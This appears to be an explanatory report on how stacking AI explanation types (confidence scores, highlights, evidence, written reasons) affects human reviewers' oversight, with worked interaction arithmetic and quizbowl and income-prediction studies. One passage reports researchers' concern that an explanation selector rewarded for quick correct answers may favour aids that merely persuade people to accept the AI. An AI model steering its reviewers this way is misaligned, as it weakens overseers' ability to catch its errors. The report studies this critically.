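# Combining several explanation types in human oversight of AI: when the effects do not add up

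## What it means to combine explanations, and why their effects may not add up

Human oversight of AI often consists of one person deciding whether to accept or overrule one output. An editor might review a sentence that software has marked as false, or a loan officer might review an applicant whom a model expects to default. The screen usually offers some help, such as a percentage, a few highlighted words, a similar past case, a link to a document, or a short paragraph of reasons. Many experiments have tested such aids, but Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), who surveyed more than 100 papers in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, noted that a single study tends to cover only a small set of them. A designer who wants several on one screen therefore has to guess their joint effect, which can differ greatly from the sum of their separate benefits.

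In this report, the reviewer is the person who judges the AI's output, the verdict is the AI's own answer, and the display is everything the reviewer sees about one case. Each kind of aid is an explanation type, and stacking means putting two or more types in one display.

### One claim, five explanation types

Suppose a newspaper checks its articles with an AI fact-checker. One article says that a city's new tram line carried two million passengers in its first year. The AI labels this statement false, but it is true, so the reviewer should overrule the AI.

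The display might contain a confidence score, which gives the chance that the verdict is correct, say 81%. A feature highlight would colour the words that most influenced the verdict, here "two million" and "first year". A retrieved example is a similar past case, here a claim about a new bus line's passengers that human checkers had labelled false. Source evidence comes from outside the model, in this case from the transit authority's annual report, which gives a count of 2.1 million. A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences, for example that new lines rarely attract so many people so early, so the figure is probably an exaggeration.

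In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim with the AI's verdict, its certainty and an explanation, and they could also use evidence. When time ran out, the evidence and explanations disappeared and participants had to decide. The experimenters also asked which of these things participants had relied on for each decision, because the decision alone does not show this.

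Retrieved examples and source evidence are easy to confuse because both appear on screen as bits of text that resemble the claim. The bus-line case helps explain why the model answered "false", since the model had learned from cases like it, but it isn't evidence of how many people took the tram. The annual report establishes that number but doesn't explain the model's answer. A reviewer who looks at the bus-line case may well conclude that the AI relied on a poor analogy, which is a reason to distrust the verdict but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

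Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia lets a person verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review don't let them verify whether the reviewer liked the film, even though the format is the same. In five of the 29 combinations of task and explanation in their table of earlier studies, the human and AI together clearly did better than either alone, and in all five the explanation allowed verification. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the fact, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

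Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an aid need not reveal the answer to be helpful. Even a plain statement of the model's overall accuracy can help if it steers people towards using what they already know. This matters when explanations are combined, because an aid that looks useless on its own may change how the reviewer uses everything else.

### The interaction, worked through

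Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as the number of AI errors that the reviewer catches. Y(none) is the outcome with neither aid, Y(A) and Y(B) are the outcomes with one aid each, and Y(AB) is the outcome with both. The separate effects are Y(A) − Y(none) and Y(B) − Y(none), and the joint effect is Y(AB) − Y(none). Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect leaves the interaction:

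Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(none)

An interaction of zero means that the effects add up exactly. A factorial design tests all four displays and so provides the four numbers. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a measured interaction is more than noise.

In a hypothetical batch with 20 AI errors, the reviewer catches none unaided, and each aid alone exposes 10. If 8 of those are the same errors, the two aids together expose the 8 shared errors plus 2 more from each aid, or 12 in total. The interaction is then 12 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −8.

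One aid can make another usable. Suppose a reviewer given only a 90-page annual report catches 2 errors, because they seldom know what to look for. A reviewer given only a highlight on "two million" also catches 2, because they have nothing to check the number against. With both aids, the reviewer knows what to look up and where, and catches 10. The interaction is +6 (10 − 2 − 2).

In the final case, each aid alone again exposes 10 errors, but the full display is so crowded that the reviewer catches only 7, an interaction of −13.

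| Invented case | Neither aid | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aids that expose mostly the same errors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 | −8 |
| One aid makes the other usable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | +6 |
| Crowded display | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | −13 |
| Two harmful aids | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

People often confuse three claims about combined explanations. A combination adds nothing if it does not improve on the better single aid. It hurts if it does worse than some other display, and one has to say which. For example, the crowded display is worse than either aid alone but still better than no aid. Saying that the effects are non-additive only means that the interaction differs from zero.

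A negative or zero interaction does not by itself show whether two aids should be shown together. The overlapping aids have an interaction of −8, yet showing both is still the best available choice. The harmful aids in the last row have an interaction of zero because their harms add up. The reviewer catches 10 errors unaided, 2 fewer with a misleading example, 3 fewer with a glib written explanation, and 5 fewer with both. The interaction is also zero if B has no effect, either alone or alongside A, in which case adding B to A gains nothing.

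### Candidate causes

The simplest reason that combined explanations may help less than the sum of their separate effects is that they repeat information. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment that presented the same feature-importance information in three formats: coloured highlights, a bar chart and a text. A display with all three would give the same information three times. Partial overlap is common in everyday life. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) give the example of a commuter who wonders whether it will rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are both useful, but each is probably less useful after the other. Whether two signals overlap in this way depends on the decision. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any non-trivial signals are substitutes for every decision problem, and found that the answer is largely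 no. Two aids that duplicate each other in fact-checking may therefore not do so in medical diagnosis.

Mutual support has the opposite effect. The commuter learns little from the dew point or the temperature alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives a pure example, in which the task is to predict whether two fair coins landed differently. Seeing one coin doesn't help, because the probability stays at one half, but seeing both gives the answer. Measured as a reduction in expected squared error, each coin is worth 0 alone and the two are worth 1/4 together, so the entire benefit comes from the interaction.

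An aid with good content can still hinder people by taking up their limited attention, a problem that theories of cognitive load address. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations in an eye-tracking experiment on nurse rostering. With explanations, participants looked longer at the explanation area and less at the shift plan they were judging. The effects were large, with rank-biserial correlations of .68 and −.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is evidence that an explanation takes attention from the case itself, but not yet that decisions get worse as a result, since acceptance of the advice and confidence in the decision did not change significantly.

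An aid can also persuade people to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found for explanations. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an older experiment on fake hotel reviews found that highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so they most likely helped by making people readier to go along with the AI, which was far better at the task than the people were. Two persuasive aids may each push a reviewer towards accepting the AI's recommendation, but once the reviewer accepts nearly everything, a second aid can change few decisions.

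A ceiling on performance can also keep effects from adding up. If one aid exposes 14 of the 20 errors and the other exposes 12, together they can expose at most 20, not 26, so the interaction cannot be higher than −6, however well the aids work together. The ceiling can be well below 100%, because the material does not always contain the answer. Sometimes people have also already used most of the information an aid provides. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' data on the sentiment of book and beer reviews, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. For the most part, they added very little information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected.

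Several of these causes can operate in the same display, but the interaction is a single number that doesn't separate them. An interaction of −8 could come from overlapping content, or from two quite different aids that the reviewer has only two minutes to use. Distinguishing these causes requires other evidence, such as which errors each aid exposes or where the reviewer looks.

### What an ideal reasoner could not suffer

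Only some of these causes would affect a perfectly rational reviewer. A reviewer who already has the best plan for responding to aid A can keep that plan and ignore aid B when it is added. The best plan for using both aids therefore does at least as well, on average, as the best plan for using A alone.

David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it, one source of information is a noisy version of another exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and way of scoring losses, finds the other at least as good. The theorem applies to stacking because a display with B removed is a noisy version of the full display. It assumes that the reasoner knows how each signal relates to the truth, chooses the best action given that knowledge, and attends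 to every signal without effort. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a single unlucky document can still mislead anyone.

Guo and colleagues conclude that an ideal reasoner who has both the input and the verdict gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from those two, because it adds no information. Anyone who expects a highlight to help is therefore assuming that people fall short of this ideal, which is a reasonable assumption. Source evidence can help even an ideal reasoner because it can add information, such as the passenger count, which the sentence about the tram did not include.

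An aid that adds no information for an ideal reasoner can still help a real one. In another of their tests, a language model playing the reviewer judged whether a model had trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns in that model's internal activity. Descriptions beyond the third gave an ideal reasoner no more information, but the simulated reviewer's gain in accuracy rose from 2 percentage points with three descriptions to 4 with five. Because the reviewer was simulated, this is only a hint about how people would perform.

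An ideal reasoner can therefore show an interaction of −8 or +6, as in the commuter and coin examples. But if reading takes no effort and the reasoner weights the evidence correctly, a second aid cannot lower the catch from 10 to 7, as it does in the crowded display. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) states that an agent made worse off by more information cannot be a Bayesian maximiser of expected utility. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) adds that, for any other decision rule, Blackwell's theorem does not guarantee that more information is harmless. When a fuller display does harm, the causes to check are the effort of reading it and the weight that reviewers give to its parts. A reviewer may, for example, give too much weight to a fluent paragraph about exaggerated passenger figures and too little to a line in an annual report.

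### Why results need splitting by whether the AI was right

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the same definitions in its review of 22 experiments. Sixteen of these report the accuracy of final decisions and eight report how often people agreed with the AI, but neither measure shows which of the two mistakes people made.

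How often people agree with an AI is an especially poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two of three cases and a person who follows it in two of the three. The person gets all three decisions right if they reject the AI's one wrong verdict, but only one right if they reject a correct verdict instead. The same rate of agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they tell good advice from bad.

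Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, for 70 correct decisions. With a persuasive combination of explanations, the reviewer accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects only 5 of the wrong ones, for 77 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by 7 percentage points, but the reviewer catches half as many AI errors. If the reviewer is there to catch errors, the explanations have made oversight worse. An interaction between explanation types can also be missed in pooled data if it adds 5 correct decisions where the AI is right and removes 5 where it is wrong.

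*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items. Showing people the AI's top two candidate answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline when the AI was correct, but brought no meaningful gain when it was incorrect. Giving people parts of the task to solve, without showing them the AI's answers, did not produce this difference.

Under these definitions, an editor who already thought the tram figure false, and then sees the verdict "false", counts as over-reliant even though the AI may have changed nothing. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review avoid this by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which requires asking for an answer before showing the advice. Fok and Weld make a deeper objection to the definitions. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time,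 deferring is sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong. That objection is fair for a single decision, but counting both kinds of mistake over a batch of cases with known answers is still the most direct way to see how a display affects the people who use it.

A more demanding standard is complementary performance, which requires the human and AI together to be more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of fake reviews in which unaided people scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%. The team missed this standard because it was less accurate than the AI alone. A team with a weak AI can meet it if the AI's answers are easy to check. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is 80% accurate works with an AI that is only 10% accurate. The person can always tell when the AI is right, so they take its answer in those cases and work alone on the rest. The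 team's accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, so the patient gets the usual standard of care, but a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Two displays that lead to the same number of mistakes can therefore differ a good deal in safety.

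## Quizbowl: guesses, highlights and evidence for experts and novices

*What can AI do for me* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) reports one of the early experiments to test several explanation types in combination. The experiment paired people with a quiz-playing computer and randomly switched three aids on and off: a list of the computer's guesses, highlights on the question, and passages that supported the top guess. Some players were trivia enthusiasts and others were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, so the experiment also compares experts with novices.

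### The game and the three aids

A quizbowl question appears word by word, and its clues run from obscure to easy. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes a question about *King Lear* that might open with a minor character and end by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. A player can buzz at any word to interrupt the question, but must then answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. Against opponents, the first correct answer wins the question, so waiting for an easier clue is risky. A player with a computer teammate has to judge at every word whether either of them can answer correctly yet.

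The computer was the guessing component of QANTA, a quizbowl system, and ran on the search engine ElasticSearch. It searched Wikipedia pages and old quizbowl questions for the best match to the words revealed so far. Under a weighting called tf-idf, a word counted for more if it was frequent in a document but rare in the others. The label of the best-matching document was the computer's top guess. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose this simple method because it is easy to explain. The matching document and words produced the guess, whereas a neural network's highlights are usually estimates of what influenced its answer.

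The guesses panel listed the computer's ten best answers with their scores. For a question about a river, "Congo River" came first with 0.1987, followed by "Zambezi" with 0.1121 and "Yukon River" with 0.0956. The scores are raw relevance scores, so 0.1987 does not mean a 20% chance of being right. Players could still tell that the computer's confidence was low when every score was low. The panel therefore worked roughly like a confidence score, but it also showed the computer's top answer and nine alternatives.

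The highlights marked the words in the question that matched the best document. The evidence panel, below the question, showed snippets from the best-matching documents. These snippets are retrieved examples, since the guess came from them, but they could also serve as source evidence. For instance, one Wikipedia sentence about the Congo can both explain the guess and help a player check it. In the tram case, the old claim about a bus line and the transit authority's report were separate documents, each with only one of these uses.

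### Eight displays, assigned at random

Three aids that can each be on or off give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 displays, one of which hides all three. Feng and Boyd-Graber drew a display at random for each player on each question, weighting each display by 20 minus the number of times the player had already seen it. A player who finished all 160 questions would see each display exactly 20 times. The weights hardly change over the first 20 questions, so a player who stopped there could have seen some displays four or five times and others not at all.

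The questions were new to the quizbowl community. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 experts through an online forum and 40 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then dropped those who had answered very few questions. This left 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600. Seven experts answered every question, while novices usually stopped at the required 20. The experts played against each other, often seeing different displays in the same match, and the novices played without opponents.

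### How the regression yields a "combo gain"

Some players know more than others and some questions are easier, so raw accuracy under each display could mislead. Feng and Boyd-Graber therefore fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) as a sum of weights:

log-odds = intercept + player + question + display + position of the buzz

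For experts, the sum also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one. A positive weight for a display means that players were right more often with it, other things being equal.

Feng and Boyd-Graber tested whether two aids did more together than separately by subtracting the weights of the two single-aid displays from the weight of the joint display. A positive result is a "combo gain" and a negative one is a "combo loss". For example, if highlights have a weight of 0.3, evidence 0.2 and the two together 0.8, the combo gain is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3.

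The same combo gain raises accuracy by different amounts depending on where a player starts. A player who is right half the time without aids would reach 62% if the two effects added up, and the combo gain would raise that to 69%. A player who starts at 80% would reach 87%, and the combo gain would raise that to 90%. Experts started from a higher accuracy than novices, so equal combo gains would have given experts fewer extra correct answers.

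### What helped whom

Highlights were the best single aid for experts, and evidence was the best for novices. Showing highlights and evidence together produced a combo gain for experts but no additional benefit for novices. Showing guesses and evidence together produced a combo loss for novices. Overall, the aids changed experts' accuracy less than novices'.

Novices buzzed at about the same point in a question as experts, although they knew much less, which Feng and Boyd-Graber take as a sign that novices were playing too aggressively. The aids made novices buzz significantly earlier still. Some of those early answers were right, so the aids did help, but novices also trusted the computer's bad suggestions too readily. Experts did not buzz significantly earlier with the aids, but more of their correct answers came early. Highlights sped up answers the most in both groups.

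On a question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience", three experts who had the evidence all answered correctly before half the question had appeared. The evidence snippet and the question both mentioned a refusal to pay a poll tax and opposition to the Mexican-American War. Among experts without the evidence, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through the question.

The same pair of aids failed on a question about Copernicus. The clue was that Andreas Osiander had written the preface to one of his books, and the snippet read "the Ad Lectorem preface to Copernicus's book was not actually by him". This strongly supports Copernicus as the answer, but three experts rejected the computer's correct guess. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" confused them. The highlights marked "preface", "book" and "Ad Lectorem", which show that the question and the snippet are about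 the same thing but not how the snippet supports the guess.

Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts gained more from combinations because they can process more information in limited time. Reading the evidence means looking away from a question that is still unfolding, and an experienced player probably knows when there is time to look. This explanation is plausible for highlights combined with evidence, but it fits the results for single aids less well, because evidence is the more demanding aid to read and novices benefited from it most.

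### How much the comparison can bear

Finding no combo gain among novices is weak evidence that none existed, because the novices gave only 600 answers, or about 75 per display. If half the answers are right and each is independent of the others, an accuracy based on 75 answers has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. An interaction combines four such accuracies, which doubles the standard error to about 12 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 23 points in either direction. For experts, with about 248 answers per display, it would extend about 12. Adjusting for players and questions could narrow these intervals, but the regression also had to fit nearly 200 weights to the novices' 600 answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber plot the combo gains and losses but don't report intervals for them in the text.

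The groups differed in more than expertise. Experts had opponents who could answer first, which gave them a reason to prefer an aid they could use without looking away, while novices could spend longer on the evidence without that risk. Experts also had more practice with the interface, averaging 66 questions each compared with 20 for novices. Any of these differences could have produced the apparent contrast between experts and novices.

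Another problem is that the combined display included something neither aid had alone. Shown separately, the highlights marked only the question and the evidence was plain text. When both were switched on, the matching words in the evidence were highlighted too. The experts' gain from the combination may come from reading the two aids together, or from the highlights in the evidence, which let a player find the relevant phrase quickly. The difference matters to a designer because highlighted evidence could be useful even without highlights on the question.

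The combo loss for guesses and evidence may arise because both panels revealed the computer's answer, which the display with no aids hid. If seeing the answer raises a novice's log-odds by 0.4 and nothing else in either panel matters, then each panel alone has a weight of 0.4. The two together also have a weight of 0.4, because the second panel adds nothing useful. This produces a combo loss of 0.4 even if the player isn't confused or overloaded. Novices had more to gain from the computer's answer than experts did, so their loss should be larger.

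The combo gain also has a technical problem. The interaction defined earlier adds back the outcome with neither aid, but Feng and Boyd-Graber's subtraction omits this term. The omission is harmless if the no-aid display has a weight of zero. But their regression has an intercept as well as a weight for each of the eight displays, including the one without aids. Raising all eight weights by the same amount and lowering the intercept to match therefore changes the combo gain without changing any predictions.

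| Invented weights | No aids | Highlights | Evidence | Both | Combo gain | Interaction with "no aids" added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All weights raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The fitting procedure returns one set of weights, but the players' answers alone do not determine which. The ranking of single aids is still reliable, as are comparisons between two pairs of aids within a group, because raising every weight equally leaves the differences unchanged. Comparing experts and novices on their gains from combining aids is less reliable, because the weights may have shifted by different amounts in the two groups.

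Finally, the regression controls for when a player buzzed, even though the aids changed that timing. If highlights lead a player to answer earlier, on harder clues, the regression compares that answer with others given equally early. The resulting weight measures accuracy at a given point in the question, but not the correct answers that players lost by buzzing too soon. This omission could matter a good deal for novices, who already buzzed too aggressively.

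The random assignment is still a strength because stronger players didn't choose their own aids. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that different aids suit different players in different settings, but much weaker evidence about interactions.

### Letting an algorithm choose the combination

If the best display varies by person and question, one option is to choose a display for each person and question. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) built a selector that chose a combination of aids before each question and learned from how well the player then did.

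The follow-up experiment also fixed two weaknesses of the first. The computer's current guess was always visible, so switching on the evidence no longer revealed it. Highlights in the evidence could be switched on and off separately from those in the question. A newer guesser based on the language model BERT, about as accurate as the experts, replaced the search engine.

A new aid called Autopilot coloured the guess red when the computer recommended buzzing and grey when it did not. The computer recommended buzzing when the top guess led the second by more than 0.05 in normalised confidence. The remaining aids were a list of the top five guesses with their confidence scores, four similar training examples as evidence, and the two kinds of highlight. Evidence and highlights came in five arrangements, since evidence could be highlighted only when it was shown. Autopilot and the list of guesses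 could each be on or off, so there were 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations.

The selector faced what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. A gambler with several slot machines has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a contextual bandit, the best machine can also depend on the situation, which the algorithm observes before choosing. The algorithm here was LinUCB. In its standard form, it gives each option the score

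θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and picks the highest. The vector x describes the situation, and θ·x is the reward that the algorithm predicts from past experience. The matrix A records the situations in which the algorithm has already tried the option, so the second term is large when it has little relevant experience. The constant α sets how much it values exploring.

The model that predicted a player's reward used 14 hand-picked features and a BERT representation of the question. Six features described the computer's guesses, such as its confidence and the gap between the top guesses. Four described the player, including their accuracy and how early they tended to buzz, and four measured how much text the highlights covered. Feng and Boyd-Graber explain in a preprint of the paper that the model's parameters stayed fixed during play, and that it received new information about the player through these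 features.

The reward was expected wins, which estimates from past games how likely an answer at a given point is to beat an opponent. A correct answer halfway through a question is worth 0.3, and one at the end only 0.05. The measure suits quizbowl, but it doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. A selector that maximises it will favour whatever gets players to correct answers quickly, and when the computer is usually right, that may include aids that simply persuade. Feng and Boyd-Graber raise this in the preprint, writing that one could equally justify calling such explanations persuasion or even deception.

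Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each on their own. Twenty experts played a live tournament of 144 questions in six rounds, in three rooms sorted by skill, and the best and worst fifth of each room moved up or down after every round. The experiment compared the following set-ups:

| Set-up | What the player saw besides the computer's guess |
|---|---|
| None | No aids (crowdworkers only) |
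| Everything | All the aids, on every question |
| Autopilot | Only the red or grey signal |
| Random | A new random combination for each question |
| Selective | The combination that the selector chose |
| AI alone | No human player; the computer followed its own Autopilot |

"Everything" was a demanding comparison because Feng and Boyd-Graber report that showing everything had been the most effective option for accuracy in the first experiment. The full display was therefore not a bad choice there, even though combining one pair of aids had led to a loss.

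Among both experts and crowdworkers, players with the selective display had more expected wins than human players in any other set-up. Experts with this display beat both the computer playing alone and the players who saw everything, and their lead over those players grew during the tournament. Crowdworkers without aids did much worse than the computer alone. With selective aids they roughly matched it, but they were only slightly ahead of crowdworkers who saw everything.

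In both groups, players with only the Autopilot signal scored below the computer alone, although they could have matched it by obeying the signal every time. Feng and Boyd-Graber read this as a sign that players in the other set-ups were doing more than following the computer. The result shows that people departed from the advice, but judging whether they did so wisely requires the other comparisons. For experts, the win over the computer alone is better evidence. Even that win does not establish complementary performance, because the tournament had no group of experts playing without the computer's guess.

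The small number of players is a more basic limitation. If the groups were equal in size, there were four crowdworkers in each of the five set-ups with a human player, and five experts in each of four set-ups. One unusually strong player could change the order of the results, and Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests. Experts also competed on the same questions, so a player who buzzed early could prevent someone with a different display from answering.

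By the end of the tournament, the selector showed experts question highlights most often, then evidence, then the list of alternatives. This matches the ranking that Feng and Boyd-Graber had reported earlier for single aids. At first the selector had shown the list most often, and the new order emerged only after about 60 questions. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the list was easier to interpret at the start and that players gradually got used to the other aids.

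Crowdworkers stopped at 60 questions, which left their selectors little time to apply what they had learned. This may explain why selection helped crowdworkers so little. The novices in the first experiment stopped even earlier, after 20 questions, so their failure to gain from combined explanations could reflect unfamiliarity with the interface as much as a lack of trivia knowledge.

The 2022 experiment tests a way of choosing displays and doesn't estimate an interaction for any pair of aids. Its results suggest that showing every aid every time is not the best policy, at least for experts. They don't show whether the selector helped by reducing how much players had to read or by withholding aids that would have misled them on a particular question. Using a selector in oversight would also be difficult because it needs quick feedback on whether each decision was right.

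### Delegation and a second opinion

The computers have since become much stronger. Carroll reports that on a recent set of questions AI answered 70% correctly and humans about 55%. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams, who played 24 matches with 16 AI agents. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken. The tournaments covered two kinds of reliance: letting an AI answer unchecked, and deciding whether to adopt its answer after seeing it.

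On the opening questions of each round, AI teammates could buzz and answer on their own, and a wrong answer barred the whole team from answering the question. Teams could mute an AI to prevent this. Given the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

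Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored better by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Explanations could not help with any individual muting decision, because the team had to decide before the AI answered.

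Bonus questions worked more like reviewing a single output. The team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. In one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine, and its first answer, nitrogen, was correct. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its answer.

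The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.2% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time, more than the 77.5% a team would get by always picking the better of its two AIs with hindsight. This is complementary performance by a wide margin, though the first answers earned no points, so teams may not have tried their hardest. Under-reliance was somewhat more common than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.7% of opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and in 1.5% of cases they gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one.

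Every bonus display contained the same parts, so the tournaments can't show what each part added. They do give some idea of which parts people used. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched the recordings and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer:

| Basis for the revised answer | Share of revisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between AIs | 54.8% | 100.0% |
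| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| Written explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| Confidence score | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| The AI's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| Random choice | 1.5% | 31.2% |

These shares are rough, since an appendix to the same paper puts the team's own knowledge at 75%. Gor and colleagues also found that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with the perfect record for agreement. If the table is approximately right, teams given several aids relied heavily on a second AI's answer, which neither earlier experiment had offered, and seldom on the confidence scores or explanations.

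An AI's agreement could also reinforce a team's mistake. Under-reliance rose to about 60% when one AI made the same mistake as the team and the other had the right answer. An aid that usually helps can thus make a reviewer less receptive to another aid. Explanations sometimes overcame this effect. In one case, an AI backed the players' guess with 95% confidence while another disagreed with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to its correct answer.

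To find out what makes an explanation convincing, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations. The best single predictor of a correct answer was a language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. A similar rating of how coherent the reasoning was reached 72%. The presence of quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which explanation people would pick, and similarity in wording to the question predicted this with 66% accuracy. Only citing specific clues as evidence was among the leading predictors of both correctness and people's choices. The analysis of people's choices covers just 90 cases, and the researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally, so features such as quotation marks may have been more common on questions where the choice was easy.

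## Predicting incomes and judging texts: confidence scores with and without reasons

The trivia teams seldom relied on confidence scores or written explanations, but they could compare one AI with another. A reviewer with only one AI cannot do this, and usually gets a confidence score instead, sometimes with reasons. Reasons take longer to read than a score, so they are worth showing only if they help in a way that the score does not.

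### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores and explanations on the same task. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each fact was shown with the number of people in ten with that attribute who earned more than that amount, to give novices a little of what an expert would know. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the AI's.

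The main experiment had 72 crowdworkers in eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether they saw a confidence score, whether they saw the AI's prediction before choosing, and whether the AI was given the person's marital status. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave the AI more hard cases than usual and lowered its accuracy to 75%, compared with an average of 65% for people working alone.

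When people saw the AI's confidence score, they adopted its answer more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the score they did so about equally often at every level of confidence. Seeing the score did not improve their final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that people and the AI found the same cases hard, and the arithmetic supports this. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree. People were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, so on average the AI was right in most disagreements, even where it was least sure. A reviewer who relies on the score alone therefore can't do better than following the AI every time, because the score helps only if it picks out cases where the reviewer is more accurate than the AI.

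In a second experiment, nine more people saw a bar chart instead of the confidence score. The chart showed how far each attribute had pushed the AI's prediction towards a high or low income. These people followed the AI's predictions about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the score or neither aid. With nine people per group, the experiment could detect only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that the chart did not affect accuracy.

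In principle the chart already contained the score, because bars that nearly cancel out mean that the AI is unsure, so someone who could add up the bars would have learned little from the score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants only checked whether the longest bars made sense. The longest bar was often marital status, which is a sensible reason to predict a high income whether the AI is sure or not.

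No one in either experiment saw the score and the chart together, so the results can't show an interaction.

### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues combined confidence scores with reasons. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks, and after screening, about 100 people used each display. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews, of beer in one and books in the other, were mostly positive or negative. Each of these tasks had 50 reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of them. The third task had 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the AI was right on 65%. The researchers chose cases so that people and the AI would be about equally accurate and each could correct the other. In the review tasks, they also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

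The simplest display with AI help showed the AI's answer and a confidence score. The others added reasons. For the reviews, they highlighted the words or phrases that supported an answer. No program could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with the AI's verdict and confidence score, and 88% when highlights were added. The spread of individual results implies a 95% interval of about −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points for the effect of the highlights, so a benefit of even one point is unlikely on these 50 reviews. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either. In all three tasks, the verdict and score alone were enough for complementary performance.

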